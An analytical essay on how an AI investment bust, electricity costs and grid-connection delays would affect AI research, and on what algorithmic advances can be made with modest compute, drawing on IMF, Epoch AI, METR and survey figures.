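Press accounts of the damage differ slightly, but both suggest a global loss of roughly 1%. The financial site 中财网, in *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026), reported that world GDP would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower. 凤凰网 reported that world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. A year earlier the IMF had modelled a milder case, a moderate fall in AI share prices combined with tighter credit. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) estimated the loss in that case at 0.4%.

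Even in its main forecast, the IMF assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The newspaper 中国证券报 reported in *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) that world GDP would be 0.6% higher by 2029 if AI investments paid off especially well.

An AI bust could slow AI research by more than a 1% loss suggests. Business R&D has tended to move about one for one with GDP, which would imply only a slight slowdown, but an ordinary recession starts elsewhere and reaches research indirectly. In the IMF's scenario, AI loses funding first, and the rest of the economy suffers as a result. The BIS lists several earlier booms that ended this way, including canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s. In each case the technology was real, but investors put in more than it could earn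 back, and the fall in investment caused a recession.

EPI's figures illustrate how this could happen in the United States. If share prices fell from 40 times company earnings to 30 times, still slightly above the long-run average, households would lose about $10 trillion. People cut their spending by about 2 cents for every dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. In the first half of 2025, AI-related investment added roughly 0.35 points more to growth than such investment normally does. If that extra growth disappeared at the same time as spending fell, the combined loss of around 1% of GDP might be enough to tip a weak economy into recession. AI-related investment has grown a great deal since then, so the 0.35-point figure is probably too low for late 2026.

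Funding could also level off without a bust. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that the largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million, and that spending then grew about 300-fold in five years. Another five years at that rate would bring the cost of the largest run to around $500 billion, which he thinks technology companies couldn't afford.

### From investors to experiments

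A slump would probably begin in the financial markets. During the week of the IMF's October meeting, shares of chip makers and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell as investors worried about borrowing costs and the profits of AI laboratories. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock market listings. If these conditions lasted a year, laboratories that lose money would have to raise capital on much worse terms, or go without.

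Orders for new chips would fall next. Cloud companies would cancel or delay data centres they had not yet started, and the construction firms that build them, which tend to have weak finances, would quickly be in trouble. As a result, researchers would have less compute than they otherwise would, but only after a year or two.

In a downturn, a laboratory can stop hiring immediately, but if it has signed a five-year contract to rent chips, it has to keep paying for them. It may then have too few people to use those chips well. Dismissing researchers also saves relatively little, because they cost little compared with the compute they use. A laboratory in serious trouble would try to get out of its compute contracts or rent out some of the capacity.

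Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers, 20 to train its next models and 30 for experiments. If it lost 20 units and cut every use in proportion, experiments would fall from 30 units to 24. But managers may well protect the other two uses, because customers bring in money today and the next models are expected to bring it in next year. Experiments would then fall to 10 units, so a one-fifth cut in total compute would reduce compute for experiments by two-thirds.

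The result depends on the starting split. A laboratory that put as small a share into final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024 might use 50 units for customers, 5 for final runs and 45 for everything else. The same cut would then remove 44% of those 45 units, which is still more than twice the overall percentage cut.

The 10 units left in the first example would probably go to the experiments most likely to improve the next product. A test of an unfamiliar design, or safety research that no customer pays for, is easier to postpone than a fix for a known weakness. DARPA made a similar choice after 1969. The damage would take time to appear, possibly a year or more, because models released during the slump would be based on experiments done before it.

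### Cheaper chips and quieter customers

There is a good argument that a bust would help some research by making chips cheaper to rent. Whoever takes over a bankrupt company's chips has an incentive to rent them out at almost any price above their running cost, since the money to buy them has already been spent.

Running an H100 costs little. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chip and its surrounding equipment costs about 12 cents an hour. Staff, repairs and the building add to this, but the price could fall well below the $2 an hour assumed earlier for the 90-day run on 10,000 chips and still cover these costs. At 50 cents an hour, that run would cost $10.8 million instead of $43 million. A university or small company that was priced out during a boom could then afford serious experiments, if it still had money.

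Rental prices for AI chips were already falling in late November 2026, without a recession. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply after years of sellers assuming that demand was unlimited. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, writes that Anthropic had handed back rented chips and SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. Parekh attributes part of the surplus to new curbs on Chinese companies, which had been using Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

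Brokers told The Information that some start-ups have also rented more servers than they need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). A surplus isn't always a sign of distress, since one of the sellers earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to a summary of that story by Faisal (2026), *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. These reports cover only a few weeks and come mostly from people who trade in chips. They show how quickly a shortage can ease, but not that the boom is over.

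Weaker demand from customers would have a similar effect inside a laboratory. If each of the 100 units in the earlier example costs $1, and customers pay $1.60 for each of the 50 units they use, revenue is $80 and investors cover the other $20. If customers then need only 40 units, the laboratory can raise its experiments from 30 units to 40. But revenue drops to $64, and investors have to cover $36 just as falling sales give them a reason to leave. The extra experiments last only until the laboratory's savings run out or its contracts let it give up the chips. A company with another source of profit, such as Google, could continue them for longer.

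Old chips also lose their value faster than the infrastructure left by earlier booms. Trains ran for generations on tracks from the railway mania, and the optical fibre that telephone companies laid in the 1990s carried internet traffic long after many of those companies had failed. An H100 needs about 70% more electricity than the newer GB200 for the same amount of work, and it will compare worse with each new generation. A bust would leave researchers with plenty of cheap compute for a few years, but the largest training runs would not keep growing fivefold a year, because that requires somebody to keep buying new chips.

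## What would an energy shortage do to AI research?

After a bust, owners keep their chips running because electricity is a small part of the cost. An energy shortage could make electricity much more expensive or leave new chips without any. Rich laboratories are more threatened by the lack of a grid connection than by high prices, while universities usually have a connection but struggle to pay for the electricity.

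### What electricity adds to the bill

A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. The chips cost far more. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of a typical American AI data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment at $8.5 billion, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The electricity would be about 6% of that.

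Epoch AI's model uses a higher electricity price, $83.40 per megawatt-hour, and adds 14% for cooling and other overheads. It also assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average. Electricity then costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total, so doubling the price would raise the total from $8.5 billion to about $9.1 billion. The lifespan of the chips affects the total more. It is about $13 billion a year if the owner has to replace the chips after three years, and about $7 billion if they last seven.

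Electricity is a similar share of the cost of a single training run. The 90-day run on 10,000 H100s described earlier would use about 31,000 megawatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $2.5 million of the run's $43 million total.

If electricity doubled in price, a laboratory with a fixed budget could buy about 6.5% less compute. The compute behind the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year, so this amounts to about two weeks of growth. The percentage cut to experiments could be larger. The laboratory in the earlier example uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for experiments, and it would lose more than a fifth of those 30 if it took the whole cut from them.

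An H100 that rents for $2 an hour would cover its electricity costs until electricity reached about $1.38 per kilowatt-hour, more than 16 times the price in Epoch AI's model. If a bust cut the rent to 50 cents an hour, that limit would fall to 34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and some European research centres paid almost that much after the 2022 energy crisis. A bust and an energy crisis together could therefore lead owners to switch off older chips that they would have kept running through either one alone.

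Planned data centres are more sensitive. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) suggests that a 10 to 20% rise in total costs could stop some projects, especially at smaller cloud companies with weak finances. If electricity is 7% of total costs, its price would have to reach roughly two and a half to four times the normal level to cause that rise. Even then, Nvidia could cut its chip prices, or companies could build in a country with cheaper power, so the world might lose less compute than the cancelled projects suggest.

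### Waiting for a power line

The United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026). The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will train models for OpenAI, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, as much as 313,000 typical family homes. To connect a site like this, developers wait in a queue while the grid operator checks that its lines and substations can carry the load, and often while new ones are built. A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid equipment for it may take five to 15, according to *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026).

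A delay is expensive if the chips have already arrived. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt site without power would waste about $660 million a month, which is more than a doubled electricity price would add in a year. A company can usually send the chips elsewhere, but it may have to split them between several smaller sites. It may also lose customers because of the delay. The Australian data-centre company NEXTDC removed contracts worth about A$140 million from its forecast for the 2027 financial year when work on a power line stalled, according to Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026).

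Texas attracts gigawatt sites because it has plenty of natural gas and relatively little regulation. But on 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections to the state's main grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited the projects in the queue. ERCOT faced requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Gillett cites a projection that AI computing worldwide will reach 100 gigawatts in 2030, so most of these requests were probably for projects that nobody will build.

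The research firm BloombergNEF nevertheless estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand, equal to about 40 sites the size of Abilene, and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order covered about 300 large data centres and left out many other projects.

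In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) linked the move to the coming election. Regulators were reviewing permits again by 18 November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). That part of the pause lasted about two months, which is short compared with the wait for a new power line. ERCOT expected to finish its audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. DCD also reported in September that Loudoun County in Virginia had voted to pause new data-centre applications.

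These pauses don't affect existing clusters. Researchers would notice them only when a cluster they expected to use opened late or somewhere else.

Smaller countries face a harder limit, because a few dozen gigawatts would overwhelm their grids. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would equal about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. All three could still host a few gigawatt-scale data centers.

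### Fifteen minutes' notice

A grid can also run short for a few hours, usually in a heat wave or a winter storm. In January 2026 the US government began letting grid operators order data centres to switch to their own backup generators. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) includes a 26 January order giving this authority to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region. PJM could use the authority only as a last resort, when it might otherwise have to cut off customers. In its June request, PJM defined large users as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 14.5 megawatts, so the rule would not cover it unless it shared a site with enough other machines to reach that threshold.

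The government issued six such authorisations, including extensions, between May and July for PJM and a second operator further west. Neither had used them by then, according to *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026). PJM came closest to using them in early July, when demand on its grid set a record and it told large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes.

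Such an order would slow research very little. The chips keep running if the generators work, and if the generators fail, a training run can restart from the last saved copy of the model. A cluster that had to stop for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its time.

Data centres can also disrupt the grid. In July a group of them in northern Virginia suddenly switched to backup power, which removed about 3% of demand at once and disturbed voltages as far away as Chicago. PJM has proposed a register of large users. It also wants the authority to disconnect users that haven't brought their own supply, or make them use less, during an emergency.

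The Trump administration also wants data centres to bring, buy or build their own power. This lets a developer avoid part of the queue, but on-site generators would probably raise the cost of the facility above Epoch AI's $8.5 billion estimate, which assumes a site that runs entirely on grid power. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that skilled workers and equipment are scarce too, and that developers are turning to technologies they had once thought too unwieldy.

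### European scientific computing in 2022

Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, and electricity prices rose sharply. The computing centres affected mostly served physics and other sciences, but they had the same kind of budgets as the universities that do AI research.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, cut its electricity use because its French supplier, EDF, asked it to relieve the grid. Hackaday's *Europe's Energy Squeeze Pushes Large Hadron Collider To Halt Operations* (2022) reported that CERN stopped its accelerators two weeks early that year. According to GlobalSpec's *Energy costs cut CERN operations*, CERN also planned to reduce accelerator experiments by 20% and prepared to run on less power if EDF had to cut supplies.

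The German physics laboratory DESY planned to cut electricity consumption at its Zeuthen computer centre by 30%, or by 50% in the worst case, according to 2022 slides on CERN's website. DESY had not yet bought half of the Zeuthen site's electricity for 2023, and the price of that half had tripled while its energy funding had not risen. The managers chose to cut the computer centre's consumption because it used half of the site's electricity and they saw no savings to make in the offices and workshops.

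Suppose the site normally spent €100 on electricity. For 2023 it would pay €50 for the half it had already bought and €150 for the rest, or €200. A 30% cut at the computer centre saves 15% of the site's electricity, all at the new price, which lowers the bill to €155. To get back to €100, DESY would have had to cut the computer centre's electricity use by two-thirds. So even with the planned cut, DESY would have needed extra money or a better price than the managers feared.

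Czech research computing had a similar shock when its electricity price rose from €0.11 to €0.29 per kilowatt-hour, even with a government price cap (Růžička and Sitera, 2022, *Impact of the energy crisis on e-INFRA CZ*). One national computing service, with machines drawing only 180 kilowatts, expected its bill to double to €700,000. The extra €350,000 would be a small expense for OpenAI, but a public service can't pass it on to paying customers.

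A government can prevent most of the damage, as Croatia's did. The academic computing centre SRCE (2022) reported that state measures had cut the October energy bill for five data centres from €77,000 to €36,000. The state also raised SRCE's budget, and its services continued as before. SRCE didn't know what would happen when the measures ended the following March.

Some centres found ways to save energy that barely affected researchers. An institute at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, had left its machines on when nobody was using them, but began switching them off after two idle hours. Other centres slowed their processors when electricity was expensive, one of several measures described in Walker's *Sustainability in HEP Computing*.

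*Navigating Energy Doldrums* (Arzt and Wolf, 2025) studies a more drastic version, in which a supercomputer varies its capacity with the electricity price. This makes more sense for old or cheap processors than for AI chips, because switching off an H100 for an hour saves about 12 cents of electricity but loses computing time worth $2.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. About 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait. By April, gas prices had risen about 70% in Europe and Asia, according to Epoch AI, but hardly at all in the United States, which already exported as much gas as its terminals could handle. Most AI data centres are in the United States, so the price rise had little effect on them.

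Chip factories looked more vulnerable because Taiwan gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas, but Epoch AI concluded that electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, used about 8% of the island's electricity in 2024. That electricity cost about $3 billion, less than 3% of the company's revenue.

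Helium was a more serious worry. Chip makers use it to cool silicon wafers, it has no affordable substitute, and Qatar produced about 30% of the world's supply. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war. But Petroni and Orru write in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that TSMC expected no significant impact, and that the European chip makers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported no disruption. These companies had long-term contracts and several suppliers, and underground stores held enough helium to meet the industry's needs for more than a year. The chip makers could also outbid almost everyone else, so the shortage probably fell on other users, such as hospitals and physics laboratories.

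The shortage lasted longer than many people expected. China temporarily banned helium exports in July, and the United States became the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). About 30% of world supply was still cut off in November. That month, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that one of the three helium suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, an American chip maker, had restricted deliveries. A chemist it interviewed had heard of no factory closures. The clearest cost to a chip maker is at GlobalFoundries, which expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin per quarter, according to TechInsights.

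The physical damage was in the Gulf, where in March drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that Amazon described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Later that month drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain services again, and the company urged customers to move their work elsewhere, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. These were ordinary cloud data centres, not AI clusters. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a gigawatt site under construction for OpenAI.

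### Inflation and interest rates

An energy shock can affect a laboratory even if its own electricity stays cheap. Oil generates little electricity, as The Information pointed out in the second week of the war, but expensive oil raises other prices, and central banks usually respond to inflation by raising interest rates.

Suppose a company borrows $30 billion for chips and repays it over five years. At 7% interest it pays $7.3 billion a year, and at 9% it pays $7.7 billion. The extra $400 million a year is two-thirds of what a doubled electricity price would add at Epoch AI's gigawatt site. American companies would pay it too, even though the gas shortage didn't hurt them.

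The Asia Group, a consultancy, warned that even a modest rise in borrowing costs could make investors reconsider hundreds of billions of dollars of AI projects not yet under construction. Higher rates would take longer to affect the $3 trillion that the five largest American builders had committed by late October.

Epoch AI estimated that the Gulf states also invest tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. Worldwide AI investment was then on track to reach $1 trillion, so losing the Gulf money would hurt particular companies more than the field. Saudi Arabia and the UAE said in March that they would not change their plans.

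Universities depend on government funding, and governments may have to pay for energy subsidies just as tax revenue falls. Public research budgets tend to stagnate in recessions, and after the 2008 crisis the worst cuts came two years later.

### Who would lose what

People with one workstation pay higher electricity prices directly, but they don't have to wait for a grid connection. A machine that draws one kilowatt day and night uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. At the Czech prices of 2022, its annual electricity bill would have risen from about €960 to €2,540, which is a lot for a student. Renting a GPU in a country with cheap electricity may be better. If the price there doubled from 8 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and the owner passed on the full increase, 1,000 hours on an H100 would cost $2,120 instead of $2,000.

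University computing centres are worse off when their energy budget is fixed, because they may have to switch off machines they have already paid for. An AI group that shares a centre with physicists would lose computing time even if its own grants were not cut.

The owners of giant clusters can pay almost any likely electricity price, so their main risk is that a new site opens years late. Such a delay would affect the largest training runs more than the search for ideas, because small experiments can run at several smaller sites, which are probably easier to connect to the grid. Experiments could still suffer if a power shortage limited a laboratory's total compute and managers gave paying customers priority in using it. The laboratory would then have a strong reason to replace its older chips with more efficient ones.

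## Can significant AI research be done on modest hardware?

A group that loses its funding or its access to large clusters can usually still find a few chips. What it could discover with them depends on how much compute is needed to find a new method, which can be far less than is needed to train a frontier model with that method.

### Thirty-six methods and their cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or earlier versions of these models. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. For each method, Barnett used the original paper to add up the operations for every model trained in that research, including test versions that leave out one part to see whether it matters. Where he could, he also recorded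 the combined speed of the chips used.

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the Transformer's central step, took about 16 times as many FLOP, on hardware equal to 2.5 H100s.

The table shows what the operations behind some of these methods would cost on H100s at $2 an hour and a third of full speed, as in the earlier 90-day example.

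| Method | Year | FLOP in published experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Cost of the operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | $67 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Negligible | 50 | Negligible |
| Tensor parallelism | 2019 | 7.0 × 10²² | 64 | $116,000 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Negligible | 479 | Negligible |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | $1,040 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Unknown | $198,000 |
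| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown | $642,000 |

About half of the 36 methods took no more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. About half also needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs, which now cost about $16 an hour to rent.

Nine methods, a quarter of the list, needed hardly any operations. Nearly all of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors had to measure the speed over a few steps but didn't have to train a whole model to check whether its quality had changed. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO spreads a model's memory contents over many chips during training, and its developers tested it on hardware equal to 50 H100s. PTD-P, which combines several ways of dividing a model between chips, needed almost ten times as many. Five of the nine needed more than eight H100s, so a small group could have afforded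 the operations but not the machines.

Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods, and 14 of those fit within eight H100s. Of the 13 methods without hardware figures, ten used more than 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s at least six weeks, so their developers probably had bigger clusters. If all ten needed more than eight H100s and the remaining three did not, 17 of the 36 methods would fit within eight H100s, so "about half" is a reasonable estimate.

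The half that needed less compute consists mostly of older methods, however. All eight methods from 2024 took at least 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute behind GPT-2, and seven of them took at least 30 times that much. Barnett estimates that the operations per method grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding methods that needed hardly any compute. The computing power of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

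If these trends continue, the median method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the chips five weeks and cost about $1.7 million. That is still 10 to 100 times less compute than it took to train frontier models in 2025, but few university groups could pay for it. The trend may overstate what researchers need, because someone with 1,000 chips will often run a bigger test than the idea requires.

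### What the count leaves out

Papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. At OpenAI in 2024, about nine-tenths of R&D compute spending went on something other than the final training runs, so the unpublished work behind a method could easily use more compute than the published experiments. If finding each method took ten times as much compute as its published experiments, 15 of the 36 would still have taken less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 21 on the published figures. The conclusion is weaker but still holds, partly because the methods vary so much in the compute they used that a tenfold increase moves only six of them above that threshold.

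Barnett also counts only the first paper on each method. Other researchers may have used far more compute to check that it works in large models, and we need separate evidence on whether discoveries made with little compute stay useful at scale. The list leaves out post-training and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. It probably also gives Chinese work too much weight, because developers like to cite themselves, and DeepSeek had invented five of the 17 methods on its own list.

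A more serious problem is that the count gives every method equal weight, so the Transformer counts no more than SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into pieces. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the measured progress to two advances, the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. The Chinchilla experiments took 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as the Transformer. Almost any laboratory could have run the Transformer experiments, but fewer could have run the Chinchilla ones. A count of methods can't show whether advances that need little compute will matter more in future than those that need a lot.

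### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100s. The model has 124 million parameters, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed the speedrun's full history in April 2026. In 22 months, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of a single run had fallen from $12 to about 38 cents.

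The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule for changing the parameters after each batch of data. Muon rebalances each change so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. It cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). In later experiments, *Muon* (2025) found that models trained with the new optimizer need 48 to 52% of the operations that AdamW, the usual optimizer, needs to reach the same loss, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.

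Chinese developers then used Muon to train frontier-scale models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. DeepSeek also used it to train V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 13,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. If the gain holds at that scale, a method that volunteers could test for less than $10 a run would save about $21 million on a $43 million training run, though only for companies that can pay for such a run.

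Muon is unusual among the 77 records because most of the speedup came from existing methods. METR found that methods imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted methods another 3 times, and methods invented for the speedrun 1.6 times, for a 31-fold speedup overall. Much of the early progress was catching up with published research, some of it from companies with large clusters. One record gained 30% just by switching to a newly released software tool. Original ideas have since become more common, making up a third of the records after the first 20. The records include only successful attempts, so the failure rate is unknown.

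People cost more than chips in this kind of research. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two regular contributors and estimated that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Running the eight chips for all 16 hours would add about $256 to the cost.

### Very small networks

Another line of research does without large language models. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), built at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. TRM has only 7 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly improving its answer. The network holds the question, its current answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle, it revises the notes six times and then uses them to revise the answer. Three of these cycles make up one step, and the model can take up to 16 steps on a puzzle.

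She tested TRM on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It solved 44.6% of the first version and 7.8% of the harder second version. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37% and 4.9%. The experiments took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $600 to rent. A related model for very hard Sudokus took less than 36 hours on a single cheaper chip. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the work won first place in the competition's paper award.

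The comparison favors TRM, which was trained only on grid puzzles, with 1,000 altered copies of each, and can't do anything else. The large models were not built for this task. Even so, one of them, Grok 4, scored much higher than TRM, at 66.7% and 16%, and the largest models have improved a great deal since.

Still, using extra computing power to train a larger network would not have helped much. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the network's layers and halved the number of times it revised its notes to compensate, accuracy on the Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that the larger network memorised its few training examples. A small laboratory may therefore be at less of a disadvantage on problems with little data than in language modelling, where more parameters and more data reliably help. But she left some questions open for lack of compute, including whether harder problems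 would need more repetitions.

Others could build on TRM cheaply. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), from the University of Düsseldorf, replaced the separate answer and notes with a single state, parts of which change quickly and parts slowly. This simpler design raised the ARC-AGI scores by 5.4 and 0.5 points. The paper also lists more than a dozen other follow-ups, one of which solves 99.9% of the hard Sudokus. Together they form a research field that hardly depends on access to large clusters, although nobody has yet shown that its methods help with general-purpose models.

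### AI agents running small experiments

Short experiments that use little compute suit AI agents, because an agent can start a run, read the result and try something else without waiting for a person. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher who helped found OpenAI, let one agent work on a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 improvements. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Critics said that companies had automated such searches for years. Karpathy replied that the older systems were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments.

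AI systems have also set records in the NanoGPT speedrun. By April 2026, the official history listed four, each credited jointly to an AI system and a human. One of these systems, described in *Aster* (2026), took eight attempts to cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. Another found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a mistake that human contributors had missed for months. METR classed none of the four records as a deep idea, but it found most of the recent human records fairly similar.

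The AI company Prime Intellect tried this on a larger scale, in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and lets contestants change little except the optimizer. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But the agents relied heavily on methods people had published. When Prime Intellect required them to come up with new ideas, they failed to improve on the starting point.

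Each of these experiments fitted on one machine, but the whole project needed more than that. It used about 14,000 GPU-hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. This is equal to 42 GPUs running nonstop for two weeks, and would cost $28,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A project made up of small experiments can therefore need more hardware than most university groups have.

Prime Intellect's later test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, gave each agent one machine with eight H200s and no internet access. The test included 153 trials with 18 models. Agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. After 24 hours, the best result from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 3,010 steps, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 3,234 on the same hardware. After 8.7 days, Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record.

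Most of the models tried similar ideas. The better ones repeated uncertain tests before giving up on an idea, and later checked whether each part of their method still helped. Weaker ones concluded that an idea had failed when their own code had crashed. So skill in designing experiments can partly make up for a shortage of chips. No model found a fundamentally new method, but they made substantial progress on one machine by searching for better combinations of known techniques.

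Agents also change which resource is scarce. In its July experiment, METR gave agents four H100 machines and found that experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, whereas human contributors spend mostly their own time. The agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. METR thinks its agents wasted compute, but that using it more efficiently would not have changed the result much. If agents keep improving, the supply of research labour will grow and chips for experiments may become the main limit, even for small projects.

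### What university researchers have

Universities produced seven of Barnett's 36 methods, and at least five of those fit within eight H100s. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the hardware available to them. A typical researcher could use between one and eight chips for days at a time, and some could use them for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s. Two-thirds rated their cluster at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting up to three days for chips. The sample was small, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

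Four A100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip before the H100, were a common allowance. At a third of full speed, they perform about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, enough to repeat all the published Transformer experiments six times. Repeating the FlashAttention experiments would take two and a half weeks. Of Barnett's methods from 2024, the one that used the least compute would take about 11 weeks.

Efficient software lets researchers do more with this hardware. The developers of Pythia, a family of open-weight models for research, trained its one-billion-parameter version on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated from short test runs that four A100s would need 41 days to train the same model with ordinary settings, but only 18 with the best combination of known techniques for saving time and memory. The 18-day run would use 72 days of total chip time, compared with 192 for the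 original. Two desktop graphics cards costing $4,000 could also train the model, but they would take more than 100 days.

Renting eight H100s for a short project would cost about $2,700 a week, but 85% of the researchers in the survey had no budget for cloud computing. For people who use their chips constantly, buying is cheaper than renting. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. At those prices, buying becomes cheaper after roughly 18 months, excluding electricity and staff.

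Since January 2024 the United States has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers researchers time on machines provided by government agencies and companies. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop, describes how groups work without such help. Researchers develop an idea on a single chip of their own, move to a handful of shared eight-chip machines, and must look outside the university for anything bigger. The shared machines are hardest to get just before conference deadlines.

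Switzerland has gone further, planning 10,000 H100s for its universities. One project using all of them for 90 days could train a model the size of GPT-4o. Many groups will share them, but even a tenth of the cluster would match the 1,000 chips that Barnett's trend implies for 2028. By contrast, a professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop graphics cards and no cluster.

### Studying models that others trained

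Most academic AI research doesn't require training a large model from scratch. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70 to 80% of researchers used their chips to run existing models, adapt them with a little further training, or train small ones. More than half analysed models, while only 17% did pre-training, on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

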